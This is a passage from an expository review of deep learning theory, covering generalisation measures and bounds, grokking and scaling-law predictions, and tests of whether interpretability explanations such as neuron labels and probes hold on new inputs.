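A measure that gives no useful guarantee might still correctly rank networks by the gap between their training and test performance. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures for this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and dropout, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset, of house-number photographs, brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same training loss, since otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the gap.

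They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of networks ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

A perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one 0. But this score can reward a measure for very little. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure which captured only the depth of a network, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this stricter score, the depth measure gets 0.11. Some of the CIFAR-10 results were:

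| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Inverse margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

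A score of −0.43 means that the spectral-norm bound ranked about 72% of the pairs in the wrong order. One reason is dropout, which usually reduces the gap but increased the spectral norms. Reversing the measure's ranking would make it a moderately good predictor, but would contradict the theory behind the measure.

The best measure ranked about 76% of the pairs correctly. For comparison, the noise in the last row has a standard deviation of two percentage points, about the same as the sampling error of a test on 400 images for a network with a true error of 20%. So the best measure did about as well as a small held-out test when only one setting changed, but much worse over all pairs.

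Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a theory can be right on average and still get the effect of some change backwards. They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks with each setting, and counted how often a measure wrongly ranked a network from one group against a network from the other. They discarded comparisons where the gaps were too close to tell apart, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width. The study covered 24 measures and about 1.6 million pairs of networks.

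Every measure ranked all the pairs wrongly for at least one change of setting. Judging a measure by one bad case among thousands is harsh, but many measures failed on most changes of depth. One of the better PAC-Bayes measures did well when the depth rose from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. Most measures did predict the effect of a larger training set.

Success at predicting the effect of depth did not carry over from one study's networks to the other's. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted it well on CIFAR-10, but in the networks that Dziugaite and colleagues trained, no measure did much better than a coin toss, even on average. This may be because most of the networks in the first study used dropout and none in the second did.

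### Same error, different measurement

If a measure captures why a network generalises, it shouldn't move much when the test error doesn't. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested this with the path norm, one of the better measures in the table. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing, using three training setups that gave almost the same test error. With one standard training algorithm, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another, Adam, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at a tenth of the step size, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000.

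They also deliberately mislabelled some of the training pictures. As the share of wrong labels rose, the path norm moved in opposite directions at the two Adam step sizes. It kept changing after the network reached 100% training accuracy, falling with the first algorithm and rising with Adam at the larger step size.

One problem is that different weights can compute the same function. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the parameter norm and ordinary sharpness but none of the answers. The path norm also stays the same under this rescaling, but Zhang and Louis prove that it can change without affecting the answers in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In these networks, two training schedules can produce identical answers at every step while the weights grow enormously under one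 of them.

A measure can also vary too little to track test error. A PAC-Bayes measure that was much less sensitive to training details had nearly the same values for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, although their test errors differed widely.

### Sharpness and complexity together

PAC-Bayes theory suggests that a network's sharpness and size should matter jointly, and Jiang and colleagues had tested formulas that combine them into one number. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared networks on each separately. When one network was lower than another on both, they predicted that it would have the smaller generalization gap. Otherwise they made no prediction. The contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that were wrong. They tested all sixteen pairings of four sharpness measures with four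 size measures.

The contradiction rate depended heavily on how far the weights were moved when measuring sharpness. For a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, the usual measure, the curvature of the loss right around the trained weights, had a contradiction rate of 49.5% when combined with the parameter norm. The rate fell to 3.4% when Cheng and colleagues instead used random changes about half as large as the weights themselves.

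The most dependable measure of size was the "function norm", the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs, regardless of which weights produce them. Combined with the larger-scale sharpness, it had contradiction rates of 1.7% to 6.6% across pools of networks with different designs, training algorithms or datasets. With the parameter norm instead, the rates were 8.4% to 30.7%.

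These results are much better than those of 2019 and 2020, but they cover an easier task. The method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other larger. It also ranks networks without estimating the size of their gaps. When the pool mixed designs as well as training algorithms, the best linear formula using this sharpness and the function norm accounted for at most 32% of the variation in the gaps. For a WideResNet (a wider relative of ResNet) without normalisation layers, the contradiction rate was 31%, and no combination did well. Cheng and colleagues also used the same networks to identify the best combinations, to find the advantage of larger changes, and to calculate the rates. The rates are therefore validation scores, and the combinations still need to be tested on new networks.

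### Guarantees from compression

Other researchers have gone back to guarantees and made them small enough to mean something. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained such a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with many more weights than training examples, by searching for the distribution over weights that made the bound smallest. Most later work relies on compression. If a file of C bits is enough to describe a network, a suitable prior gives that network a probability of about 2^−C, and the KL term becomes C ln 2. With probability 1 − ε, and leaving out a small correction,

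true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / (2n)]

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) describes its bounds as far from tight and uses a hypothetical example to show how much more compression would help. An ImageNet network with 10% training error and 30% test error is compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size the paper's method could reach. With 1.28 million training images, the formula would bound the true error at 36%. At ten times the file size, the bound is about 92%. By 2022, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, better compression had reduced the bound for one ImageNet network to 40.9%.

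*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argues that compression alone is enough to explain much of how networks generalise, but Zhang and Louis disagree. They found that most of the value of these bounds came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose with more data until it was close to that network's test error. The KL term hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. A heavily compressed network has little room to memorise, so its training error is a fair guide to its test error. The generalisation that needs explaining is that of the original network, whose training error is near zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had similarly suggested that compression may remove the very complexity that makes bounds on the original network fail.

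*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds for language models that guarantee anything, treating each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) lists three problems with that approach. There were too few documents for a tight bound, the compression greatly altered training, and the resulting models wrote poor text. The 2024 paper counts tokens (words or pieces of words) as examples instead, and obtains bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that tighten as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. Larger models have a less variable loss and are less affected by rounding their weights.

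The guaranteed loss can still be far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) guarantees a loss below 14.84 bits per token for the early language model GPT-2 Small, whose measured loss is 7.37 bits. A loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 165 tokens, and a loss of 14.84 bits to guessing evenly among about 29,000, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the guaranteed loss is 13.60 bits and the measured loss is 6.43. With 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, the guarantee for GPT-2 Small was worse than random guessing.

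Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give the closest match in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They further trained a language model with four billion weights on problems that a program can check. Their bound covers only this training, so the file has to describe only the change from the original model. They trained a "teacher" without tight limits on the size of the change, then trained a "student" to imitate it. The student's change depends on a small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. It was also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, which proves that the student learned something that carries over to new problems.

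The guarantee covers only the student, which kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy. For the 456,285 training problems in mathematics, the formula allows a change of only about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte, for a margin of 7.5 points. The guarantee also assumes that the original model was fixed independently of those problems, so the proof doesn't apply if they were already in the text that model learned from.

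### Marginal likelihood as a predictor

The marginal likelihood also needs only training data, but it has had mixed results in experiments. Lotfi and colleagues tested it on a curve built from nine waves of different frequencies, comparing a model with all nine waves to a simpler one with three. The nine-wave model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50 points, but the marginal likelihood was higher for the simpler model until there were 297, because the nine-wave model had predicted the early points so poorly.

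They also compared 25 image networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Nobody can compute the marginal likelihood of such networks exactly, so they used a standard approximation based on the curvature of the loss. With a prior that kept the weights close to zero, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. Looser priors reversed this correlation, even though the choice of prior hardly affected accuracy. Adjusting the prior to the training data restored the positive correlation for some types of network but not for others. The conditional marginal likelihood, which is close to a held-out test, was positively correlated with accuracy whichever prior they used.

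Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. The bound came close to the measured errors, ranked MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, and tracked the fall in error as the training set grew. This is compatible with the result from Lotfi and colleagues, who compared different networks on the same data, because Zhang and Louis kept the type of network fixed and varied the data. The bound relies on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide, and they computed it for two-category versions of the datasets. It also doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it can't help to choose between two ways of training.

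### What a measurement can stand in for

When data are plentiful, a held-out test estimates accuracy better than any of these numbers. Zhu and colleagues could have held out 10,000 of their mathematics problems, about 2%. Hoeffding's inequality would then give a margin of 1.4 points for the teacher as well as the student.

The bounds are weakest when data are scarce and every example is needed for training. With 1,000 examples, a compression bound has a margin of ten points only if the compressed network file is smaller than 25 bits, about three letters of text. Holding out 200 of them gives a margin of 9.6 points for a network of any size.

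A measure can help rank networks similar to those on which it has already worked, but it may still fail when the inputs change. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered versions of the test images. Measures that predicted the generalization gap on clean images did not reliably predict it on the altered ones, and some that had looked weak became more useful.

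Generalisation bounds are most useful for proving that a particular network has not simply memorised its training set. The proof needs no held-out examples, but so far it usually applies to a compressed or randomised version of the network, not the original. The evidence that the other training-data measures work comes from held-out scores on other networks, so developers can use these measures to skip some tests only after researchers have run many held-out tests to check them.

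## Do theories of learning predict networks they were not built on?

Theories of learning contain constants that researchers fit to known training runs, so a theory can overfit those runs just as a network can overfit its training examples. A proper test therefore uses held-out runs, with the theory's formula and constants fixed beforehand.

A new run is a weak test of a theory if it differs from the runs the theory was built on only in its random starting weights. A new step size or weight decay is a harder test, and a new architecture or task is usually harder still. A law that works for many small networks may fail for large ones. If runs with identical settings differ by 20% because of their starting weights, a formula that ignores those weights can't predict single runs much more closely than that.

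### The delay before grokking

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predicted how many steps pass between a network's memorising its training examples and its grokking, the late jump in held-out accuracy. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. In their theory, weight decay shrinks the memorising network until its weights are small enough for it to generalise. The formula is

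delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the sum of the squared weights when training accuracy reaches 99%, and V* is the value of that sum at which the network starts to generalise. The step size is η and the strength of weight decay is λ.

At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, which lowers the sum of squared weights by a fraction of about 2ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, that is 0.2% a step. In practice the sum fell only about a quarter as fast, because AdamW's other updates counteract the shrinkage, and κ corrects for this.

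Truong and colleagues measured the constants on ten runs with those two settings and arithmetic modulo 97, and found κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501. A typical V_mem for their transformers was 11,800. The logarithm of 11,800/2,501 is 1.55, and dividing it by 0.000504 gives a delay of about 3,080 steps. The measured delay was about 2,800 steps, but this doesn't test the formula, because the constants came from the same runs. With a step size ten times smaller and the same V_mem, the formula gives 30,800 steps. Networks trained with that step size grokked after a median of 35,600 steps.

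They then predicted the results of 46 other runs, in three nested groups of 26, 34 and 46. The error is the average distance between prediction and result, as a percentage of the result. The errors on just the runs added by each larger group can be calculated from their published figures.

| What the added runs changed | Runs added | Error on added runs | Error on all runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
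| Step size or weight decay | 26 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Type of network | 8 | about 19% | 18.0% |
| Size of the addition table | 12 | about 38% | 23.3% |

Grokking times in the calibration group varied between sets of starting weights, with a standard deviation of about 20%. If this variation is normally distributed, even a perfect formula would miss single runs by about 16% on average, so an error of 17.7% is close to the best possible.

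A simpler rule, that grokking time is inversely proportional to ηλ, would also have done fairly well. Scaled from the calibration transformers, which grokked at about step 3,000, its predictions would have differed from the median grokking times of the nine settings in the first group by about 23% on average. The formula's use of the weights therefore improved the predictions, but most of the 41-fold range in delays came from differences in η and λ.

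The second group of eight runs is a weaker test than it looks, because only the weight decay was new. The runs used a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network than a transformer, but four of the ten calibration runs had also used one.

In the third group, the error was 9.5% for arithmetic modulo 89 but 69.5% for modulo 53. The pooled error of 23.3% does not show this difference, because 34 of the 46 runs come from the easier groups. Truong and colleagues found that V* changes with the size of the table. They suggest using the ratio V*/V_mem instead, which is steadier, at about 0.195 for transformers. But with a fixed ratio and the same κ, the formula gives about 3,200 steps for every table, while the networks took a median of 8,100 steps at modulo 53 and 2,600 at modulo 113. They also based the suggestion on the test runs, so testing it would require new runs.

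The formula requires each run's own V_mem, so nobody can use it until the network has memorised its examples. It also predicts an infinite delay when there is no weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay.

Truong and colleagues also intervened on the supposed cause. When they held the sum of squares constant after memorisation, or switched off weight decay, none of six networks grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three untouched ones did. In three other runs they cut every weight by 10% at the moment of memorisation. The formula predicted that this would shorten the delay by about 420 steps, but the median delay rose by 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 longer. They attribute this to the weights also having to change direction, which takes time and is not sped up by a uniform cut. Three runs are too few to settle this, but the result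 suggests that a formula can predict undisturbed runs well and still get the effect of an intervention wrong.

### The size at which grokking begins

When small networks learn modular arithmetic, their held-out accuracy often rises along with their training accuracy, so they do not grok. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) asked how large a transformer must be before it memorises its training data before it generalises. They trained networks of many sizes on half of the equations for division modulo a prime number. To see how fast each size memorises, they also trained networks on random labels that took the same amount of information to store. They theorise that grokking begins at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

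For ten primes from 97 to 139, the sizes at which the two measured times crossed were in almost the same order as the real starting points (rank correlation 0.988), but the real starting points were about 32% smaller than predicted. The comparison is less independent than a true forecast because the time to generalise was measured in networks trained on the same task at the same sizes.

A harder test came from extrapolation. Song and Ye fitted one formula to each time:

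time to generalise = A pᵃ / Pᵇ

time to memorise = B exp(γf)

Here p is the prime, P is the number of weights, and f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the training labels would fill. The other letters are constants fitted to the ten primes. As p rises, the table grows and memorising takes longer at every network size, while the time to generalise falls slightly. At p ≈ 168 the two curves stop crossing. The formulas therefore imply that no network, whatever its size, will grok consistently for larger primes. Song and Ye defined consistent grokking as grokking from all ten sets of starting weights.

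This risky prediction was roughly right. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked consistently. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, all within the 95% interval for the limit (149 to 193). Song and Ye say the results "are not perfect quantitative matches". They also found that the gap between predicted and real starting points changed with the training settings, so each new setup needs its own calibration. Truong and colleagues could reuse their constants in new settings, but not reliably for new table sizes.

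### Extrapolating a scaling law

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of phenomena such as grokking in real applications, and that researchers tend to invent a separate explanation for each. Scaling laws have a much more practical use. Developers train a series of small language models, fit a formula to their losses, and predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. The best-known formula comes from the work of Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on a language model called Chinchilla:

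L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes E as the irreducible error, which would remain however large N and D became. The other two terms fall as the model and its training data grow.

A computer has to search for the five constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the original procedure, which starts from each of 4,500 points on a grid, improves the constants step by step, and keeps the best result. The outcome depends on how the researcher measures the misfit between predicted and real losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives two fits to the same 217 Chinchilla runs, all of which used fewer than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. One fit compares the losses themselves, and the other compares their logarithms.

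With N in millions and D in billions, the first fit has E = 1.9051, A = 4.0005, B = 1.0509, α = 0.3511 and β = 0.4587. For a model with 10 billion weights and 200 billion training tokens, N is 10,000 and D is 200. The formula gives

1.9051 + 4.0005/10,000^0.3511 + 1.0509/200^0.4587 = 1.905 + 0.158 + 0.092 = 2.155

Training this model takes 1.2 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is at least twelve times as many as any run in the fit used. The table compares the two fits for three models: this one, a smaller one and a much larger one.

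| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Direct fit | Logarithmic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.525 | 2.525 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.155 | 2.150 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.948 | 1.937 |

The fits agree within the range of the data but diverge beyond it. One large held-out run might therefore show which is better, while more small runs would help little.

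The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the plots and found that the published formula did not fit them. Its estimates also disagreed with those from the other two methods in the same paper. The search for the constants had stopped too early, and the main text had rounded them too much. Rounding matters because the exponents apply to huge numbers. With a trillion tokens, an error of 0.005 in β changes the data term by about 15%. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. After Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, it agreed with the other two methods. The original data were enough to expose the mistake, so it is still worth checking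 a formula carefully against known runs before any held-out test.

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The run took about 10²³ operations and finished with a lower loss than predicted. A lower loss is good for developers, but a miss in either direction counts as error when testing a law. Because Marin published its prediction first, nobody could adjust the law afterwards to match the result.

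Such forecasts hold only for a particular way of training. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the description of a model from another Marin series, says that the recipe aims for the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers who want a model that takes less compute to run may train a smaller one for longer, which makes training less efficient. Predicting the average loss is also not enough to predict what a model can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse as the average loss falls smoothly, and that no simple family of formulas fits all these patterns.

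### The argument over learning mechanics

Even a perfect scaling-law forecast would not explain why loss follows a power law. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict the power law's exponents from the data and the network's design. They still argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging, and that it makes quantitative predictions experiments could disprove. The theory aims to predict averages, such as the loss or the overall curvature, rather than every weight.

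One of their examples is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the training loss around the current weights. When a network trains on its whole dataset at every step, its sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays close to that value. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. The reason is clearest for a bowl-shaped loss with curvature s, where each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. At s = 90 the factor is −0.8, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the bottom. At s = 110 it is −1.2, so each jump is 20% larger than the last. In a real network, these growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. The rule held for three architectures at several step sizes. Anyone can test it on a new network by choosing η and calculating the limit before training. Researchers still can't explain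 quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who writes as LawrenceC objected that the field has mainly produced theories that "retrodict known empirical phenomena". Such theories explain results people already had, which philosophers call accommodation rather than prediction. LawrenceC also called learning mechanics "far less ambitious" than the stronger programmes for understanding networks' internals, because it cannot reveal the algorithm that any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely accept that limit and leave individual algorithms to mechanistic interpretability, so this second criticism counts more against their title than against their predictions.

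A few days later, LawrenceC partly changed position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, after reading more about networks of unlimited width. In one version of that limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network learns no new internal features, and real networks often do better than this theory predicts. In another, called mean-field theory, the weights move enough for features to change. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs extended this approach to deep networks and produced a method called μP, which adjusts the starting weights and step sizes to the network's width. If the theory is right, the best step size for a narrow network with μP will also be about the best for a wide one.

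μP predicts that step sizes tuned on a narrow network will also work on a wide one. This is a prediction about held-out runs, since developers tune the narrow network and then train the wide one only once. If the prediction were wrong, the failure would be obvious and expensive. LawrenceC concluded that at least this line of theory had "made falsifiable predictions that have been confirmed in practice". The original review had already named μP as the main exception, while noting that simple toy models can yield the same rules. LawrenceC's view of μP's origin then changed, because it turned out to come from years of cumulative theory and not one person's inspiration. LawrenceC still thinks nobody has explained why training finds networks that generalise, or which features they will learn.

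A more sympathetic response, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, proposes the scaling exponents as a test. An exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm, so calculating it correctly would suggest that a theory had combined all three properly. One correct exponent could still be luck, particularly when several competing theories each have adjustable assumptions. A series of exponents for new datasets, calculated before anyone trained the networks, would be much harder to get right by accident.

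### Does singular learning theory predict generalisation?

The same posts revived a dispute about singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the share of settings with a loss below some threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered. Suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight doesn't matter, and 1% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², only about 0.008% do. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 divides the first share by 10 and the second by 100. The share is proportional to the threshold raised to the power of the learning coefficient, which is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second.

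Watanabe showed that when a Bayesian learner has a large number of examples, n, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about the learning coefficient divided by n. In a classical model, the coefficient is half the number of weights. If that held for a network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 examples, the excess would be 16, far too high for the network to be useful. But if so many weights were redundant that the coefficient was only 500, the excess would be 0.01. The theory therefore shows how a very large network could generalise.

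In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, one reader suggested that this already explains why ordinary training works. On this view, simple functions need fewer precisely set weights, so they occupy more of the space of possible settings, and training finds them first. Other commenters, including a defender of the theory, thought this went too far. The theorems are about Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings at once, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through them. The theorems also show that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not that those solutions are good. One could build a model in which a huge number of settings produce the same absurd function, and that function would have a low learning coefficient.

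The defender accepted that a theory of how generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens, but expected the theory to be more closely linked to ordinary training than it appears. Specifically, the defender expected the Bayesian probabilities of different regions of weight space to determine, to a significant degree, which region training reaches, but conceded that most of the work to show this has yet to be done.

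The sharpest disagreement was about the number of examples, n. Watanabe's formulas keep only the terms that dominate when n is large. A critic argued that large networks generalise from so few examples that the dropped terms may matter more. The defender replied that physicists and statisticians use such approximations successfully all the time, and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic thought theoretical calculations could also help, and doubted that current methods for estimating the learning coefficient measure it. The critic tentatively guessed that in most reasonable cases Bayesian networks generalise correctly at values of n too small for the formulas to apply, and invited the defender to predict the opposite.

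## Do explanations of a trained network hold on inputs they were not found on?

Explanations of a trained network often hold on new inputs of the kind they were found on but fail on other kinds. Researchers have found such failures in labels for single neurons, in small classifiers that read a network's activations, in circuits, and in simplified copies of a network. Randomly splitting the data used to find the explanations would have missed many of these failures, because both halves would have had the same wording, subjects and length.

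### Labels for neurons

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly run thousands of inputs through the network, take the ten or so that activate the neuron most, and label the neuron with something those inputs have in common. The label will fit those inputs because the researchers based it on them, so checking it against them doesn't show whether it holds on others.

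In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, across several collections of text. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora were about what a song meant. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones gave the date of an event and described it. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described a character taking something out of a pocket or bag. Each collection suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the labels were all different.

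Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the random draws. A random direction is a weighted sum of all 768 neurons in the layer, with weights chosen by chance, so there is no reason to expect it to stand for anything. The samples were small (25 sets from neurons and 33 from random directions), but finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron has that meaning if annotators find patterns just as often for random directions. Across four collections, the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns.

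The cause is partly geometric. BERT represents each sentence as a point with 768 coordinates and puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the subject of its furthest sentences differs from that of other collections. The most unusual Quora questions, the 1% that lay furthest from the others, filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the effect persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10%.

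Some meanings did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one collection and almost none in four, so those few relationships are real, but a researcher with only one collection could not have picked them out.

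A random split would not have helped with neuron 221. If the researcher had found the label on half of the Quora questions, the top examples in the other half would probably have been about songs too, and the label would have passed.

Top examples also mislead within a single collection. They show how many strongly activating inputs fit the label, but they leave out inputs that fit the label without activating the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table scores four possible labels. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

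| Label | Activating pictures that fit | Fitting pictures that activate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A check on top examples uses only the first column, where the broader label "animal" does as well as "pet". The second column can't separate "pet" from the narrower label "dog". Overlap distinguishes "pet", the correct label, from both.

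Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 methods of scoring neuron labels. They took neurons with their correct or best-fitting labels, then either removed the label from half of the inputs that had it or added it to an equal number of random inputs that did not. A sound score should fall in both tests. The score based on top examples, the inputs that activate a neuron most, never fell when they added labels. Only five methods passed both tests, including overlap and ordinary correlation. Plain accuracy failed because most neurons are inactive on most inputs, so a label that hardly ever applies is nearly always right. Some researchers compromise by taking half of the test inputs from the top examples and half at random. Correlation measured that way fell in only 60% of cases in the added-label test, compared with 99.9% on purely random inputs.

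Oikarinen and colleagues also say that researchers should score a label on data they did not use to write it. For a neuron like 221, the data would have to come from several collections as well.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't represent the property, because the probe itself can learn which words are nouns from activations that only identify the word. Researchers still often conclude from an accurate probe that the network represents the property.

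In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to check whether a probe is memorising words. They used ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from those numbers, choosing among 45 tags. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a randomly assigned tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't represent these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

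| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These accuracies, in per cent, come from sentences outside the probes' training set. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on photographs with random labels, held-out accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the networks had memorised the labels. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe also memorised random tags, but it still scored 92.8% on new sentences. They had held out sentences but not words, so most of the words in the new sentences had already appeared in training. The makers of MNIST avoided this problem by keeping all of each writer's digits in either the training set or the test set.

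Dropout, the usual precaution against overfitting in probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it makes words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best way to do the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it little like language. One can add that a high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did.

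Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to judge a probe. Newer versions test for the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states from the same position. The paper scores probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another.

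### Sparse autoencoders on shifted data

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands or even a million. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. If so, a probe built on a handful of features should rely on fewer accidental cues than one built on raw activations, and so lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

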